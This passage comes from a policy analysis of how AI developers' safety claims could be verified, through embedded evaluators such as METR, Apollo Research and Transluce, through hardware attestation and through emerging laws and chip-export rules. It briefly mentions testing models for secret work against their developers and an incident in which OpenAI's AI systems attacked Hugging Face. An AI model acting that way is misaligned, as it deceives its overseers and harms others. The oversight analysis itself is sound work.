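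It is also partly conjecture that a company would gain nothing by going first. The first company to attest its training would have to accept slower runs and extra reviews, while its competitors could keep making similar claims without evidence. If customers and regulators treated both kinds of claim alike, the first company would gain nothing. Yet AI companies sometimes copy each other's safety measures. In September 2026, Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same.

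### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He modeled this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes him calling his proposal "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to limit the speed of AI development. Baker, Harack and others have proposed hardware to check similar promises.

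In an earlier, smaller trial in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. xAI did not take part.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require the team to remove sensitive details but cannot veto its conclusions.

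OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce, both of which test AI models for deception, published terms that differ from METR's at Anthropic:

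| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception |
| Main limits on publication | Redaction of sensitive details | Redaction, and special rules for what employees say | Redaction, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

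Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls its confirmation an "attestation", but it is an ordinary company statement and does not involve hardware.

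Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

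Gyges also objects to the Anthropic arrangement, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses not to withdraw. Similarly, a company that volunteers signed attestation evidence can stop sending it unless a law or contract requires it to continue.

### What people can establish and what signatures can

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic shows how much people with access can learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though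 they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

No TPM or TEE could have established that conclusion. Signed hashes might show which programs ran and, with suitable meters, how much compute they used, but deciding how much of the progress came from AI required judging evidence that even METR and Anthropic found hard to interpret.

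METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Hardware could confirm that nobody had altered either report, but not that the public one gave a fair impression.

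Readers outside Anthropic have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions about risk. By contrast, anyone with the right reference values can check the signature on an attestation, but that verifies only a narrow claim.

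| Question | Evaluators with access | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Did training encourage a model to deceive? | Can study training records and test earlier versions | Cannot tell |
| Is the company's public account fair? | Can compare it with internal documents | Cannot tell |
| How much compute did a run use? | Can read the company's figures and question staff | Could sign a reading if the chips had a suitable meter |
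| Is the served model the one that was tested? | Depend mostly on company records | Can match the hashes if the service attests to its weights |
| Did the software change after the evaluators left? | Cannot tell | A new measurement reveals the change |
| Did the company hide a training run? | Employees or records may reveal it | Cannot tell from the machines that report |

The evaluators' access during development matters because some failures happen long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the recent incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A certificate for the finished weights would not have revealed the problem either.

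People are also better placed to notice omissions. An employee may mention a project that the company left out of its declaration, or they may read an internal message about an unfamiliar cluster. How much they notice depends heavily on the terms of access. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees can hardly do that if the company chooses which of them may speak freely.

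On the other hand, evaluators see mostly what the company's systems show them. If METR receives a saved copy of a model and a log of how OpenAI trained it, METR has to trust that the log belongs to that copy, or rerun part of the training. Evidence like PAL\*M's would link the log to the copy, and would remain usable after the evaluators' six weeks or four months had ended.

The largest gap in attestation is the lack of reference values that an outsider can trust. Evaluators could fill it by auditing the private code behind a published hash. Transluce's published terms provide for access to models, tests, transcripts and safety documents, but not to signed evidence from the servers.

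## What regulators would need before relying on hardware evidence

An evaluator who works inside an AI company by invitation has to leave if the company withdraws the invitation. A law can create a lasting right to check, and legislators in Europe and the US have begun to write such laws. So far, these mostly require companies to provide documents. To rely on signed evidence from hardware, a regulator would need rules, standards and people as well as chips that can sign.

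### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for evaluations that others could reproduce. The Commission says the chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company can show that its evaluations are reproducible by, for example, giving its test data, test code and a description of the computers it used to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

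The code also requires companies to protect their models' weights. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they must keep a registry of every device that stores an unreleased model, prevent copying to unmanaged devices and restrict physical access to data centres. A company could use TEEs to meet some of these requirements, but the requirements are meant to stop theft. The code describes an outside attacker as a group of about ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A regulator checking the company's own claims would have to guard against the company itself, which already has physical access to its data centres.

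California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Illinois went further with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 2028, developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a significant change from self-reported compliance.

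The change is smaller for compute. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures. An Illinois auditor could compare a company's figure with its logs and cloud invoices, but most of those records would also come from the company. Illinois also counts both floating-point and integer operations, while the EU threshold of 10^25 counts only floating-point ones. A run that used 9 × 10^25 floating-point operations and 2 × 10^25 integer operations would pass the Illinois threshold if the two kinds are added together, but a meter that counted only floating-point operations would put it below.

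None of the thresholds covers computation after training. In Ansari's example, a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 training operations to gain an ability, but a model trained with 10^24 might match it by making many attempts at each answer. Even a perfect signed meter on the training cluster would miss the computation used for those attempts.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. None of the three is law. Approving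 or blocking a model would achieve little unless the government could tell whether the model in use was the one it had examined.

### Location checks on exported chips

Congress is closer to requiring evidence about AI chips for another purpose, stopping smuggling to China. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that carrying out the act would cost the government about $12 million by 2031, if Congress provided the money.

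In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. It could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site
- periodic "attestations" by a reliable company that it can account for all the chips
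- location checks by timing a chip's replies to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- another method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

"Attestation" here means a company's statement, which no hardware has to sign. Only the location check would need evidence from the chip. The amendment would also bar the department from requiring kill switches or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and from applying any of its rules to chips inside the United States. A regulator checking an American company's domestic training cluster would therefore gain nothing from it directly, although chip makers might develop useful firmware to comply.

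Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits published estimates that location checks need little more than a firmware update and a few dozen servers.

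Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits would give a company time to move incriminating items off-site before the auditor arrived. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at short notice. The objection is sound, and it also applies to any regulator that tells an AI company in advance when it will ask for a TPM quote.

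The proposal has advanced quickly since then. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding a group of chip bills to the defence package. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which borrows language from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House might vote within days. The proposal is not yet law, and its wording may differ from June's.

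### The regulator's procedure

Suppose a regulator wanted to use hardware evidence to check an AI company's claims. It would need eight things, and it could borrow parts of most of them:

1. A precisely worded claim, which names the model, the service and the dates. The EU code's glossary is a starting point. It recognises that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, but it does not tie a version to a hash.
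2. An evidence format. The IETF's RFC 9334 supplies the roles and vocabulary, and the Trusted Computing Group's specification defines a TPM quote. Both are finished. The IETF's work on tying evidence to a particular connection has produced only a document on goals and use cases.
3. A source of reference values. NVIDIA supplies them for its GPUs. Server manufacturers mostly do not publish theirs, and CoRIM, a format for doing so, was still an IETF draft in early 2026. No standard format exists for model weights.
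4. An accredited verifier. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Nobody yet accredits auditors to check attestations from AI systems.
5. A right of access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois developers must give their auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish.
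6. Rules for failed checks and outages. The June chip amendment has the nearest model. It would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs.
7. Protection of secrets. In Illinois, developers may redact what they publish but must keep the originals for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
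8. A sanction. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties under SB 315, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes. The June chip amendment would treat a breach as a violation of US export-control law.

Illinois provides more of the items on this list than any other jurisdiction described here, but its audit assesses only whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. A company with good paperwork could pass without any hardware attestation. Morrison Foerster also reports that developers must publish certain summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. A computer can compare these summaries, but it can't use them to check whether the company's servers match the description.

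Of the things regulators would need, qualified verifiers are the scarcest. The blog AnIntent reports that NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected to the Illinois bill, arguing that there were no recognised audit standards or certified auditors. NetChoice's members have an interest in weaker rules, but the objection is hard to dispute for attestation. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that people broadly expect companies to use the four largest accounting firms. Companies might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR, Transluce and Averi. The accountants know how to run an audit and the evaluators know AI models, but verifying hardware evidence also requires the ability to read event logs and recognise when a settings file has not been measured.

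Regulators would also need evaluators to be independent. Under the EU code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An auditor that earned most of its income from one AI developer would have trouble meeting that definition.

Rules about outages affect how much computing a company could hide. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers with eight chips each, and 0.1% of them fail the daily check for innocent reasons, so the regulator gets ten alarms a day. If the regulator allows three days for repairs, about 30 servers, or 240 chips, can be out of contact at any moment without breaking a rule. At 10^15 operations per second each, 240 chips working all year would perform about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, more than seven times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A regulator could reduce the risk by capping each server's time out of contact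 and inspecting a random sample of those under repair.

### One claim taken through the list

A developer may claim that the model it serves to the public is the one its auditor tested. This is among the easier claims for hardware to support, because it mainly requires comparing hashes.

Such a claim is hard to word because a company may compress the weights differently for different chips and use different instructions for different customers. With three compressed versions and two sets of instructions, it serves six combinations, and the auditor may have tested only one. A usable claim might read: "During March, every answer sold under this model's name came from one of the six listed combinations." The auditor would then have to test all six or explain why testing one was enough.

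The EU code shows how a regulator might handle such differences. It lets a company treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one if the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference could materially increase the risk. Two models might meet this test and have unrelated hashes. A hash check can show that the model has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the change matters. The company would therefore need to register each new hash with a short justification before using the model.

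For Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the case would stop today at the second step, evidence, because as of May 2026 none of them offered attested answers through its main model service. An auditor could read the deployment records, question the engineers and compare test answers, but would have no signature linking the tested weights to a customer's answer.

A smaller provider on confidential NVIDIA GPUs could get further. Its serving program would hash the weights as it loaded them and include the hash in the signed evidence. The missing standard for weights matters less here, because the auditor had the model during the test and could hash it then. The provider and auditor would only have to agree on how to order and hash the files, and to include the file names. NVIDIA could supply the values for the GPU's firmware. For the server's own firmware, the auditor would probably have to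 accept values recorded from the provider's machines.

Legal gaps would then complicate the case. The regulator would have no accreditation scheme to help it judge whether the auditor had checked the signatures properly. A right of access to "all materials" might cover source code and logs, but a company could argue that this right did not allow an auditor to enter a cloud provider's data centre and record each server's key. Without a list of those keys, the auditor could not rule out that the signatures came from a specially prepared machine.

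The word "every" in the claim is also demanding. Suppose the provider sends 2% of requests to a different model. An auditor who sends 200 requests that look like ordinary ones has a 98% chance of reaching that model at least once:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

If the provider diverts only 0.1% of requests, the chance of detecting it falls to 18%. If every answer came with signed evidence, customers' own software could check far more requests than any auditor could send.

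An Illinois audit covers a developer's compliance with the act, including its published safety framework. A developer that promised in its framework to serve only tested models would face more scrutiny on this point than one that made no such promise, because the auditor would have a promise to check. A regulator would therefore do better to require the promise than to wait for companies to volunteer it.

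### The treaty case

A state checking another state would need the same eight things, but could borrow much less from existing law.

| Requirement | Within one country | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values | The chip maker and an auditor | Values that both sides work out from code and chips they have examined |
| Verifier | An auditor who meets a legal standard | Joint inspectors or an international body |
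| Access | A legal right, which courts can enforce | Consent, which a state can withdraw |
| Secrets | Confidentiality rules | A neutral data centre that releases only results |
| Failed check | The company explains and inspectors visit | Deadlines agreed in advance, or each side will suspect the worst |
| Sanction | Penalties | The other side leaves the agreement or retaliates |

The first row is the hardest to fill. A domestic regulator can accept NVIDIA's signature when checking another company, but a rival state may reject any chip maker whose keys the other government could control. Harack and colleagues therefore rely on simple network hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. They deliberately made their scheme hard to satisfy by assuming that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve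 quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it too.

States could begin with agreements that are easier to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared project is verifiable today, because the partners can see enough of the project to know how it uses the resources. Agreements to share chips or knowledge are also verifiable, with political limits. Rules on what data centres compute are not yet verifiable, and the team's estimate of five years of serious effort is for making them so. The team points to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

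Ansari recommends building regulation in layers. National regulators would start with cloud billing records, checks on customers' identities and the power to order cloud providers to cut off a customer. Countries could then align those rules through something like the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. A formal treaty would come last. These rules could spread without anyone accepting a rival's chips, but they would not cover computers that a developer owns.

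### How long the hardware would take

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne and others, estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. The estimate concerns new features that can withstand attacks by a chip's owner. TPMs and NVIDIA's confidential mode already exist, so the estimate is not a reason to delay using them where weaker protection is enough.

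Development and adoption would together take between five and a half and eight years. If the firms started in January 2027, they would finish development between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari compares a similar timetable with how long a few manufacturers will continue to dominate advanced chips. While they do, a handful of governments can require a feature in almost every new chip. Ansari expects this dominance to end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are rough judgements, but if the pessimistic one is right, even the fastest schedule would finish slightly late.

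Audit methods also need more development. The most demanding audit in Ansari's survey is AAL-4, the highest of four assurance levels that Miles Brundage and co-authors defined. It requires hardware attestation, inspections and destructive tests. Brundage and co-authors judge that the highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Even with finished chips, audits would still need inspectors, laboratories and the legal right to cut open a company's hardware.

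### Whether to require attestation now

Some argue that governments should require attestation early, because chip makers will not build secure chips until a large customer wants them. NVIDIA began its research on confidential GPUs at one customer's request, and a legal requirement would make every AI developer a customer for secure chips. Each year of delay also adds more chips that lack these features and would take years to replace. Foster's account of NVIDIA's private assurances supports a further argument, that regulators may never learn what is feasible from an industry that hopes to avoid the rule.

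Opponents of an early mandate would wait for standards and rely on inspectors in the meantime. Ansari argues that laws which depend on unfinished technology are unenforceable and damage the regulator's credibility, and that governments should "fund the R&D" instead. Aarne, who wants the technology to succeed, also thinks governments cannot mandate it without precise standards. An early rule might even lock in a weak design, since many of the flaws researchers have found in current hardware can be exploited with only cheap equipment and physical access. It would also favour NVIDIA, because Google's and Amazon's own AI chips lack comparable attestation.

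The argument for waiting is strongest for training, because attestation of a full-scale run is unproven and confidential mode slows training much more than well-tuned serving. The hardware for confidential serving is already on sale. A regulator could reasonably require companies now to register the hashes of the models they serve, and to supply signed evidence wherever their chips can produce it. Companies whose chips can't produce it would have to accept more inspections, which would give them a reason to ask their suppliers for the feature.

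The June chip amendment would work in similar stages. At first it would require only techniques that were feasible when it became law. The Commerce Department would then study improvements within two years, including the cost of defeating them on a large scale, and could make them compulsory up to two years after that. The department could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and certain other conditions were met, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. With a similar schedule for AI developers, chip makers would know what to build, and the rules would not require it before it existed.

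Illinois's audits start in January 2028. Even on the fastest version of CNAS's timetable, a chip that could resist tampering by its owner would not be ready until some months later. The first auditors will have to work mainly from documents, interviews and whatever attestation the companies' existing machines can supply.
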